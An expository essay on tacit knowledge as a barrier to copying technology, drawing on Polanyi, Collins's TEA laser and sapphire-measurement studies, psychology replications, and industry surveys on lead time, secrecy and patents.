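# Tacit knowledge as a barrier to copying technology

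## What tacit knowledge is and how it could protect a lead

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that nobody has put into words or symbols, and that perhaps nobody can. Explicit knowledge is recorded in words, diagrams, data or code, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge can affect how long a firm, laboratory or country stays ahead in a technology, because a rival with the full plans often still cannot build it.

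Iran's work on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, is a small example. The engineers had the materials and plenty of information on how to build the machines, yet a significant number went out of balance and destroyed themselves. According to *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), this happened because technicians were assembling the parts without fabric gloves, and a single drop of sweat is more than enough to wreck a centrifuge that turns 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The engineers worked this out by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks.

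That delay was short, and its cause, once found, could be explained in one sentence. Other copiers have lagged by years or decades, and in those cases it is much harder to tell whether they lacked skill or something more ordinary, such as money or good steel.

### Polanyi's idea and a working definition

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain who turned to philosophy. His best-known statement of the idea is "we can know more than we can tell." He had a political motive for it. According to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013), Polanyi feared that governments would try to plan science. If the knowledge that research needs is so personal that only researchers have it, no ministry can run research for them. Many people who do not share his politics have also found the idea useful.

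Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with a cyclist who knows how to keep her balance but cannot tell how she does it. She may even have a quite wrong idea of how she does it and still keep cycling. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of knowing a thing. The cyclist has focal knowledge of the ride as a whole, which she attends to, and subsidiary knowledge of the many small muscular acts she relies on, which she knows only through what they contribute to the ride. She can describe the ride, but she can describe those acts only badly or not at all. If she turns her whole attention to them, her performance breaks down, as a batsman's does when he looks at his bat instead of the ball.

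Polanyi found the same structure in recognition and judgment. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the student has to learn to see them at the bedside. British police at the time could build a likeness of a suspect from a file of 550 facial features, but it served only as one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough to recognise someone. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a man called Gold, his suspected accomplice, he hesitated to identify him, and recognised him only from a film of Gold walking. A good deal of technical judgment, such as whether a weld is sound or a reading is an artefact, is plausibly tacit in the same way.

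A plainer definition is more useful for studying copying. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie (1996) defines explicit knowledge as whatever people can formulate in words or symbols, and so can store, copy and transfer by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated completely explicitly", so impersonal means cannot fully carry it. People pass it on through practice and personal contact, which is one reason so many trades have apprentices. It can also disappear, because skills decay without use. If no new generation learns them, anyone who wants them back has to work them out again, as archaeologists have done with flint knapping. MacKenzie and Spinardi apply this argument, controversially, to the atomic bomb. Economists and sociologists disagree about whether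 some tacit knowledge can never be made fully explicit, and the words "and perhaps cannot be" leave that question open.

### How unwritten skill slows a copier

Anyone who steals a blueprint, reads a patent or takes a machine apart gets the explicit knowledge in it for a fraction of what it cost to produce. Skill that exists only in people is harder to take, because a rival has to either spend time with somebody who has it or rediscover it. The leader may be able to prevent that contact by refusing visits or keeping staff at home. Either way, the leader gains lead time, the period before anyone can match what it sells or uses. Dennis, who writes about nuclear weapons, thinks time is all it gains. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", a phrase he admits is infelicitous, because a programme without that knowledge will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take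 longer, but is unlikely to be stopped altogether.

Copiers also have trouble knowing how much work remains. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes the position of an experimenter who cannot repeat a published result. She can give up, try again, arrange a visit to the original laboratory or announce that the result does not hold, but she has no good way to weigh these options because she cannot see what she is missing. Commercial and military rivals should face much the same problem, and a programme is easier to cancel when its managers cannot estimate how far it is from success.

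But a working example gives every copier an encouragement the inventor lacked, because it shows that the technology is possible. A physicist told Collins that starting a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. "Once you know it will go you can do it," he added.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins has watched scientists at work since the early 1970s. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which he calls relational, somatic and collective.

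Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could tell but has not told. Collins's earlier sapphire paper lists most of the reasons. The holder may want to keep techniques secret, or a journal may have no room for them. Two laboratories may attach importance to different variables, so one does not think to mention a detail and the other does not think to ask about it, which Collins calls mismatched salience. Some things are easy to point at but hard to describe. Sometimes the holder does not know that a habit matters. Stradivari's apprentices, for example, adopted his varnish long before anyone recognised what it did for a violin. The Iranian gloves are also an example of relational tacit knowledge, since one line in a manual would have supplied what was missing.

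Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. The standard example is riding a bicycle, which a beginner cannot do just by learning the physics of balance. In science, Collins and Evans's *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* uses the term for the embodied skill an experimenter needs to build or handle the apparatus.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it only by living in that group. Native speakers form acceptable phrases without knowing how they do it, and they keep up with changes in usage without instruction. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic tacit knowledge, but riding through the traffic of a particular city also takes a collective kind, a feel for what drivers there will do. Collins and Evans give the scientific example of judging other scientists' skill and trustworthiness. This judgment matters most in novel research, where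 results conflict and nobody can yet tell from the result alone which team did the experiment properly.

The kinds of tacit knowledge protect a lead to different degrees. A rival can close a gap in relational knowledge in an afternoon, through a frank conversation or a defector. Somatic knowledge requires practice, which takes time and spoils material. To gain collective knowledge, a rival must place people in the group that has it or develop a comparable group. Gaps in collective knowledge may be rarer than they sound, at least between established scientific communities. When physicists in Glasgow learned a delicate measurement from colleagues in Moscow, Collins found that none of the knowledge that passed between them was collective, because both groups already shared the broad language of science.

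### How observers infer it, and what else could explain the failure

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holders have not put into words, sometimes because they cannot. Observers cannot see it directly, so they infer it when a copier who has the documents tries and fails, then succeeds after spending time with someone who can already do the thing, through a visit or by hiring them. Collins noticed this pattern as a master's student, among physicists trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. He told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that nobody who worked from the published articles alone could get one to lase.

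The inference is reasonable but not certain, because meeting an expert can change more than the copier's skill. The expert may bring better equipment, let slip a secret, or convince the copier that it is worth continuing. A copier who never meets an expert may also fail for reasons unrelated to skill.

Secrecy is the explanation for a lead that is closest to tacit knowledge. Collins lists "concealed knowledge" as a type of tacit knowledge, though he finds that type philosophically dull. But secrecy and tacit knowledge differ considerably for a rival. A rival who steals a written procedure from a locked cabinet gets explicit knowledge, but not the tricks that the team uses daily and has never written down. Those tricks are tacit even if the team could easily write them down.

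Differences in materials or equipment could also explain why a laboratory fails to copy a result. For about twenty years, the Moscow physicists claimed that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away far more slowly than any Western laboratory could observe, and their Western colleagues could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals. That explanation became less likely when the Glasgow group, working with a Moscow physicist, measured the slow decay and then found similar decay in American-grown sapphire. Few cases allow such a clear test of whether materials explain the difference.

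A copier may also fail because it lacks money or capable institutions. Dennis's list of what a state needs for a nuclear weapon, which he calls incomplete, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, a test site, and institutions able to manage large-scale construction. The US Army put its wartime bomb project under Leslie Groves, the general who had built the Pentagon, and Dennis counts Groves's managerial ability among the reasons the project held together. A copier with excellent physicists but no manager like Groves might well fail, and it would be wrong to attribute that failure to the physicists' lack of tacit skill.

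Low absorptive capacity is the most awkward rival explanation. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows and comes partly from its own research. Copying requires a wider sense of the term, which covers whatever a copier must already know and own to use outside knowledge at all. The American physicists who built the bomb had a good deal of absorptive capacity. Dennis points out that many had been radio amateurs, and so could solder, trace faults in vacuum tubes and read circuit diagrams before they entered a laboratory.

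Absorptive capacity is hard to separate from tacit knowledge because it is itself partly tacit. Soldering, for example, is a manual skill. Still, lacking general competence in a field differs from lacking the specific skill needed for one product. A copier without general competence will also fail at related tasks. If a copier does well at related tasks and fails only at the product it is copying, there is a much stronger case that it lacks a specific skill. Failures by strong copiers are therefore stronger evidence of a missing skill than failures by weak ones.

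### Is it unwritten or unwritable?

The economists Cowan, David and Foray, in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), doubt that tacit knowledge explains as much as people who use the concept suppose. Codification means making tacit knowledge explicit or building it into a device or kit, and on their account it is largely a matter of costs and benefits. The costs include inventing a vocabulary and drafting, testing and updating instructions. The benefits depend on how many people will use the result and for how long, so a company about to open ten factories has much more reason to codify than six colleagues who share a room. Much knowledge is therefore unwritten only because writing it down has not been worth the cost, so the lack of a written version shows little about whether one could be produced. Cowan, David and Foray also warn that experts who have thoroughly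 absorbed a manual stop consulting it, so a visitor who sees them working without one may mistake written knowledge for tacit knowledge.

The history of laboratory technique gives them some support. When the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers have since built the method into a machine, and users need little more than training on that machine. Collins himself describes this as a general pattern, in which scientists learn to name what they had been doing without realizing it, and eventually somebody packages the experiment as a ready-to-use product. But he also describes how a skill can become common while remaining tacit, when enough people learn it from one another without anyone writing it down.

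Those who hold that some knowledge cannot be written down have an older answer, from Polanyi. He granted that motion studies can identify the separate acts that make up a skill, but a learner who masters each act must still discover how to coordinate them. Similarly, instruction succeeds only through the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry it out, and a pupil who manages this "will have discovered for himself something we have not been able to tell him." A longer manual does not remove the difficulty, since somebody has to understand that too. On this view, codification changes which tacit skills a user needs but never removes the need for them entirely. The PCR machine partly supports this view, as its operators still need training, though of a much cheaper kind.

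LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper on how facts travel, finds that Polanyi used the idea in both a weak sense, in which the rules of a skill can work without being stated, and a strong sense, in which nobody could state them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out a weakness in the strong version. A person may know how to do something without being able to explain it, but there must be some answer to the question of how it is done, so in principle it could be written down. Fodor also argued that if a machine could simulate the behaviour, its program would be that answer. The LSE paper rejects this step because similar outputs may have quite different causes.

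Collins thinks the dispute makes no practical difference to experiments, because new ones will always pass through a stage in which nobody fully understands them. It does matter for copying. If the barrier is mostly the cost of writing things down, a rival with money can get past it by paying a few insiders to write, and a leader can raise it by keeping its methods off paper. If the barrier is in the nature of the skill, a rival can use money only to hire people and give them time to practise. The economists seem to have the better account of knowledge that is old and stable. Their account is weaker at the frontier, where a lead is worth most, because the people who would write the manual do not yet know which of their habits matter.

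Definitions will not settle how much of a given delay comes from missing skill. Five questions help to sort the cases:

1. What did the copier have? Published articles, stolen drawings, a finished specimen and the help of a former insider are very different starting points.
2. What was missing? The answer should name the thing, as "gloves" does, and not merely report that something was lacking.
3. How long was the delay, and compared with what? A copy that took four years looks slow beside the act of reading the plans and may look quick beside the original project.
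4. What ended the delay: a visit, a hire, a machine bought ready-made, or the copier's own trial and error?
5. Does missing skill explain the delay, or would secrecy, poor materials, lack of money, weak institutions or low absorptive capacity explain it as well or better?

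## Laboratories that struggled to repeat published work

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, whose builders Harry Collins began studying as a student, is a good test of whether documents are enough to copy a technology, because it was cheap and anyone could see whether a copy worked. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of carbon dioxide lasers by raising the gas pressure. These lasers need an electrical discharge that spreads evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures the current tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt. Early in 1970, when nobody else had got above about half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure.

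The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to build up, and sent the discharge across the beam instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. Gibson, Kimmitt and colleagues (1975) report in *A wide bandwidth detection and display system* that tens of kilovolts across a centimetre or so of carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium gave infrared pulses of megawatt power, each a few hundred nanoseconds long. The earliest design, the "pin-bar" laser, was named after the shape of its electrodes. A later design, the "double discharge" laser, used a preliminary discharge to prepare the gas for the main pulse, and its electrodes could need complex machining.

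Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reports that the TEA laser first ran early in 1968 and was then kept secret for two years for military reasons. When the inventors finally submitted an article, the journal rejected it because the referee did not find it particularly interesting. Most British scientists heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and the first full journal article followed in June.

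### Tracing who had learned from whom

In the summer of 1971, Collins looked for every British laboratory that had built or was building a TEA laser. He asked at each one for the names of others and found seven: five university departments and two government laboratories. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications and searched for articles that cited the original papers, but he found no more. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The lasers differed visibly in design, so he could question people closely about where each feature had come from.

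Collins's map of the main transfers of knowledge has twelve links. Four involved somebody moving for a period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls. Nearly all the links grew out of existing relationships. One North American laboratory got an introduction to its source laboratory because one of its members had been best man for somebody who worked there. Only one link began with a letter to strangers, and at first it looked likely to fail. Much of the exchange in Britain went through a single government defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon. It was far enough ahead of the universities to lose nothing by helping them.

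The interviews confirmed what Collins had noticed as a student. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished drafts and internal reports, but nobody had got one to work. Two people also described failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that successfully passed on the skill had a working laser.

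Money does not explain these failures, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and most of that went on mirrors, oscilloscopes and detectors that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built a pin-bar laser could make another in a few days, though a double discharge laser might take several weeks. These estimates could be optimistic, as *Building a TEA Laser* (Collins and Harrison, 1975) describes an experienced builder who struggled to get a second laser working.

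### What the articles left out

Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists also held things back in person. No laboratory refused a visit outright, but some hosts showed only part of the apparatus, and others answered every question but volunteered nothing. The second tactic works well because visitors rarely know which questions matter. One scientist claimed to tell "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." The university groups mostly feared that larger laboratories would take their ideas and get ahead. When Collins told them who else in Britain was working on the same problem, they made no new contacts.

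Other omissions were unintentional. Collins's best example appears in Physics Today. The laser's circuit diagram shows a wire running from a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire is then too long, and its inductance, the property that makes a conductor resist a sudden change in current, is too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

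Explicit knowledge could also mislead. One source laboratory correctly described the shape of its electrodes with a set of equations, but gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory did not know that this precision was unnecessary and found the electrodes impossible to make. Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well.

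In some cases the inventors could not have helped even if they had been completely open. One of them said he had four theories of how the double discharge laser worked, and that they contradicted each other. Only his earlier experience allowed a Canadian scientist to see that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a part everyone then thought unimportant. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed, and they gave up without working out why.

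The delay was fairly short. Eighteen months after the announcement, seven British laboratories had built the laser or were building it, whereas the Canadians had kept it secret for two years before announcing it. The strongest rivals, Grimbledon and a French laboratory, had a double discharge laser no more than six months after the Canadians did, although neither seems to have thought of the simpler pin-bar design. Collins accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading anything about it. Lacking the skill therefore seems to have delayed competent groups by months, while secrecy protected the lead for longer.

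### The sapphire measurements

The delay was much longer, about twenty years, for the Moscow measurements of vibrating sapphire. The dispute was over the quality factor, or Q, which measures how slowly a vibration dies away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in Q/(πf) seconds. The small samples in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the highest Moscow figure, 400 million, corresponds to about 53 minutes, and the best Western figure before 1999, about 50 million, to less than seven. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, where it would reduce noise.

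To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and follows the decay with a laser. The instrument cannot separate energy lost inside the crystal from energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air. The losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else)

A very good crystal gives a poor reading if it hangs in a poor sling. Mistakes nearly always lower the reading, so the low Western readings were weak evidence against the Russian claim.

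In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of Russian sapphire, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying it with twenty different suspensions without measuring a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece had never been as good as he had told them. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a week with ninety hours in the laboratory, the group measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which is good evidence that the Glasgow group had learned the skill.

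The Glasgow group learned some simple techniques from Checkhov. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every run, but he halved that time and kept the best vacuum for the final measurements. He used a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in sympathy with the crystal and drain its energy. He also replaced their steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk, which needed a little grease. He used lard, or ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists tried the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so their notebook records a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

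The right amount of grease was harder to pass on. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One experimenter judged the amount by looking at the band of grease the thread left on the crystal, and said he had "a feel for what's enough". The group also had to learn how long to persist. Before the visits, they accepted a figure as final if it stayed the same over a morning's runs. Checkhov would make one small change after another for days before he believed a figure.

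A book by Vladimir Braginsky, who led the Moscow group, and two colleagues had already mentioned that a fatty film such as pork fat is important where the thread touches the crystal. It also included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. The Glasgow group learned how much these details mattered by watching someone apply them.

### The part that trust played

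The visits also gave the Glasgow physicists confidence in the Moscow group's results. Western scientists had few ties with Russian ones and little idea how to rank Russian research groups, and some Western universities had let the Moscow group know that they did not trust its results. The Moscow group had done nothing to correct the impression that it might have special crystals grown for the military. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow team were convinced by how carefully the Russians worked, although they had not seen a single high reading. Their confidence lasted through months of failure, including the episode of the bad crystal.

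Collins argues that this trust helped the measurement succeed, because without it the group would have had little reason to keep trying. This complicates the case as evidence for tacit knowledge, since the visits gave the Glasgow group both skill and a reason to persist, and one laboratory's experience isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. A visit was probably not the only way to succeed, either. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result using tungsten wire. Collins attributes only part of the twenty-year delay to the missing skill.

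As a simple remedy, Collins proposes that authors report how hard an experiment was as well as how they did it. He calls this a "second order measure of skill". In his invented example, a team writes that its first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven two-hour runs. A reader who had failed thirty times would learn from these figures that this was normal, though not how to grease a thread. Collins admits that, under current conventions, such a frank account would look like weakness.

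### When the skill came in a box

Many users no longer needed to know how to build a TEA laser once they could buy one. The Canadian inventors sold patent rights to two firms, and by 1974 two or three companies were marketing versions. One British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own. Three of the seven British groups mainly wanted the beam for other experiments, so a finished laser could meet their needs. The manufacturers still depended on the inventors, who gave them engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy along with the patent rights.

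Ernest Lawrence invented the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles to smash atoms, at Berkeley. According to Dennis, Lawrence's group published many papers about early cyclotrons, but builders elsewhere often could not get one working without one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimental nuclear physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Today a company can buy a synchrotron, a more sophisticated accelerator, for industrial uses such as making computer chips, and the buyer doesn't need to have trained with Lawrence. Similarly, users of PCR machines don't need to have trained with Kary Mullis, who invented the method.

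A purchased machine removes its user's need for skill, but somebody still has to know how to make it. A rival with enough money and a willing supplier can get the results by buying the machine, but to make its own it must learn what the manufacturer knows, which the manufacturer's customers cannot teach it.

Better documents can replace only part of this tacit knowledge. By the time Collins published his study, an unusually detailed article on the double discharge laser had appeared, with scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special cutting tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that decided to build from it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, the group changed the electrodes from aluminium to graphite and contracted out the machining.

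### How far the evidence supports tacit knowledge

Collins's laser study covers twelve laboratories and one device, and he says he chose a field that suited his argument. The technique was new, so few people had learned it in their training, and much of the skill showed in visible hardware. He also relied on people's memories, although he criticises other sociologists for asking scientists where their ideas came from, since scientists often forget. His interviews took place soon after the events, and he could compare people's accounts with the apparatus in front of him, but the accounts could still be mistaken.

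The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. Any serious builder could telephone somebody, and most did, so it is not surprising that all the successful ones had been in contact with somebody. The useful evidence comes from people who tried with documents alone and failed, but Collins says only that there were several, not exactly how many or how long they kept trying. Visits can also transfer materials. Checkhov brought silk thread to Glasgow, and the Russians had found that other silks gave lower readings, so the thread itself may have caused some of the improvement there.

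More recent evidence comes from psychology, where many well-known results have failed to hold up since the early 2010s. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, followed 16 Dutch projects that set out to repeat earlier experiments. They interviewed the leaders and about twenty other researchers, and watched the work in six of the projects. Many of the researchers had expected simply to follow the original instructions, but they often had to ask the original authors what the instructions meant. One said her team could not have repeated the analysis without those conversations. She thought the original paper was good, and blamed the difficulty of writing everything down. Newer protocols also needed explaining, and a laboratory manager who worked on several large replications regularly had to ask the people who had written them for clarification.

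Training in these projects also relied on example. One assistant had to be "strict and cold" to put participants under stress, and she learned this by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants first, so that they knew how the stress felt.

This supports Collins, with some reservations. Much of what the psychologists lacked was detail that an author could supply in an email. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, and it fits the economists' view of codification well. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues also selected the material that bore most directly on Collins's concepts, including tacit knowledge, so they could illustrate his ideas more easily than refute them.

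A failed copy is also harder to interpret in psychology than in laser building. A laser either produces a beam or does not, and everyone knew that the Canadian one worked. When a psychology experiment fails to repeat, the second team may have lacked skill, or the original effect may never have existed. Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress. Researchers need to know the right result to judge whether an experiment was done well, but they need a well-done experiment to find the right result. Many of the Dutch teams tried to avoid the argument by registering in advance what would count as success. This moved much of the disagreement to before the data came in, but in one project across several laboratories, team members agreed on the data and still argued over whether to call the replication a success.

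The one statistical hint that skill matters is open to the same doubt. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* (2019) reanalysed a large project that had repeated published psychology studies, after rating how much expertise each repeat would need. Among studies rated as needing moderate or greater expertise, most of the repeated effects were close to zero, with a small group of medium to large ones. Studies that needed little or no expertise did not show this pattern, although the originally published effects had looked much the same in both groups. The paper treats the result as preliminary and suggests that the replicating teams may have departed from the original methods in ways that mattered, even though many of the original researchers had helped to design the repeats. Missing skill could explain the result, but a simpler explanation is that more of the original findings from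 the demanding experiments were false.

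## What firms say protects their inventions, and how costs fall with practice

Most of the physicists Collins studied would help a colleague who asked, within limits. Companies have more to lose, because a firm may never recover the cost of its research if rivals can copy the invention at once. In two large American surveys, economists asked research managers what kept rivals from copying their firms' inventions. Neither survey included a question about tacit knowledge itself, but some of the methods listed, such as lead time and the learning curve, depend partly on it.

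### The Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reported the results of what is now called the Yale survey, answered by 650 research executives in 130 lines of manufacturing. The executives described what was typical of their industry rather than their own firm, so they didn't have to reveal company policy. They rated six ways of protecting an invention from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), once for new products and once for new production processes.

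| Method of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |

Firms rated patents as the least effective protection for processes, and as much less effective than lead time, learning and service for products. Secrecy worked better for processes than for products, probably because a firm can keep a process inside its factory but has to sell a product to customers, who may include its rivals.

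An inventor must publish the method to get a patent's temporary monopoly, so a weak patent could leave the inventor exposed. The executives complained mainly that competitors could legally "invent around" a patent by reaching the same result in a slightly different way. Some also complained that the patent document disclosed too much. Executives in two to fourteen industries, depending on the type of innovation, reported that a patent made copying cheaper or quicker. This is evidence that published documents can help a copier, though only in a small minority of industries.

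Patents did matter in drugs and organic chemicals, where product patents scored 6.5 and 6.1, against 4.5 in semiconductors, 3.8 in aircraft and 3.4 in computers. Among the eighteen industries with ten or more responses, drugs was the only one in which most executives rated product patents above every other method. Levin and colleagues think this is because a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but has trouble deciding whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in substantially the same way. So the industries with the strongest patents are not necessarily the ones where copying would otherwise be hardest. A drug company may need a patent because a competent chemist can work out how to make its product.

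Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, reported a second survey, run from Carnegie Mellon University in 1994, of 1,478 industrial research laboratories. They replaced the seven-point scale by asking each laboratory for what percentage of its recent innovations each method had worked. For products, lead time averaged about 53 per cent, secrecy 51 and patents 35. For processes, secrecy averaged about 51 per cent, lead time 38 and patents 23. Manufacturers of drugs and medical equipment reported that patents had worked for about half of their product innovations.

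Patents were still at or near the bottom in most industries, but secrecy had moved up to rank with lead time for products. The Carnegie Mellon list also included complementary manufacturing facilities and know-how, which is closer to tacit knowledge than anything in the Yale survey. This item averaged about 46 per cent for products and 43 for processes, but it combines a factory, which a rival can buy or build, with the ability to run it well.

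The newest comparable figures come from the US Census Bureau, which from 2008 surveyed more than 40,000 businesses a year about research and innovation. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025) analysed the answers up to 2015 in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*. Among American firms, 5 per cent called ordinary patents somewhat or very important, and 14 per cent said the same of trade secrets. Most of these firms do no research, so the survey's raw sample, which has a much higher share of research firms, is more useful here. In that sample, 35 per cent rated patents important and 52 per cent trade secrets. Trade secrets rated higher even in the life sciences, where 63 per cent of firms nationally called them important, compared with 53 per cent for patents.

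These results agree with the earlier surveys' findings on patents and secrecy, but they add nothing about lead time or manufacturing skill, because the census questionnaire left both out. The questionnaire mostly recorded what firms of very different kinds think of legal protection, and their views varied greatly with size. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, a longer version of the same study, found that the largest firms attached about three times as much importance to patents as the smallest did.

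### What lead time and secrecy include

The high scores for lead time and secrecy can be explained without tacit knowledge. A trade secret may be just a written recipe. An early seller may keep its lead because customers trust the brand, because it has already built a service network, or because no rival thinks the market worth entering. Levin and colleagues point out that an innovator gains lead time without any effort to protect the invention.

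They asked the executives how long it took to copy a rival's innovation and how much it cost, then compared the answers with the ratings for lead time and learning. Most comparisons showed no correlation, and the statistically significant correlations were very weak, with coefficients below 0.15. Executives who thought lead time gave strong protection did not, in general, report that copying was slow or expensive. An innovator can profit well from a head start even when the invention is easy to copy.

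The ratings are also opinions. Zvi Griliches, an economist who commented on the Yale survey when it appeared, pointed out that one person's five might be another's four or six. He reanalysed the data and found that the ratings for patents differed clearly between industries, but those for learning and for sales and service differed hardly more than they would by chance. He wrote that such questions were about "different ways of succeeding, not about properties of an industry". The Yale ranking of methods held under several ways of averaging the answers, so patents were probably weak protection in most industries. But the survey is a poor guide to which industries get the most protection from experience.

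Levin and colleagues also asked executives how firms learn about a rival's technology. On average, the executives rated doing their own research as the best way, at 4.76 for processes and 5.00 for products. Reverse engineering scored 4.83 for products but only 4.07 for processes. Hiring the rival's research staff scored about 4, and talking to its employees scored lower. If skill carried by people were the main obstacle everywhere, hiring should have scored higher.

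The average hides differences between industries. In one group of 43, personal contact mattered most for learning about processes. Hiring a rival's researchers scored 5.1, the highest of any channel, and conversations scored 4.8. In another 19 industries almost nothing worked well, and hiring scored 2.4. Levin and colleagues admit that the statistical fit of these groups is poor. The channels also overlap in practice. A firm that does its own research may rediscover by trial and error the same tricks it could have got by hiring someone, and a licence often brings training as well as the legal right to use the invention.

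### How soon rivals know, and how long they take to copy

For *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), the economist Edwin Mansfield, with Schwartz and Wagner, collected data from firms on 48 new products. They found that copying a product cost on average about 65 per cent of what the original had cost, and took about 70 per cent as long. These costs included everything needed to bring the copy to market, such as plant, equipment and the first production runs, so they don't measure missing skill alone. Still, copying would have cost much less if knowledge of the invention were all that copiers needed.

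In about one in seven cases, copying an invention cost at least as much as developing it. Mansfield and his co-authors attributed this to the innovator's technical edge, often know-how that came from long experience with related products and does not appear in a patent. This is the clearest evidence for tacit knowledge in these studies, but the explanation came from the firms, and know-how that is missing from a patent can still be written down in a company's internal manuals.

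The estimates from the Yale survey are in the same range. In 58 of 127 industries, the typical answer was that copying a major unpatented new product cost 51 to 75 per cent of the innovator's research budget, and in another 40 it was 76 to 100 per cent. Executives in only four industries thought a timely copy was impossible. Routine unpatented products cost less to copy, most often 26 to 50 per cent of the innovator's research budget.

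Patents raised the cost of copying more in some industries than in others. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner estimated the increase at 30 percentage points in drugs, 20 in chemicals and 7 in electronics. Levin and colleagues estimated 40 points for drugs and 7 to 15 for major electronic products. Copying was expensive with or without a patent in some industries, such as guided missiles, food-processing machinery, electric welding equipment and gears. Levin and colleagues presume that products this complex are hard to reverse engineer.

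Information about a new product spreads much faster than copies of it. Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, asked 100 American firms when their rivals usually learned of their plans and inventions. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. Information about processes leaked only a few months more slowly than information about products. Rivals learned through suppliers, customers, meetings, patents, dismantled products and staff who changed jobs.

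The Yale executives thought that leads on major products often lasted longer than a year, which suggests that knowing how an invention works is not enough to copy it. In 89 of 129 industries, their typical estimate of the time to match a major unpatented product was one to three years. For a routine unpatented product, the most common estimate was six months to a year, so rivals could have a copy at about the same time as they learned how the product worked.

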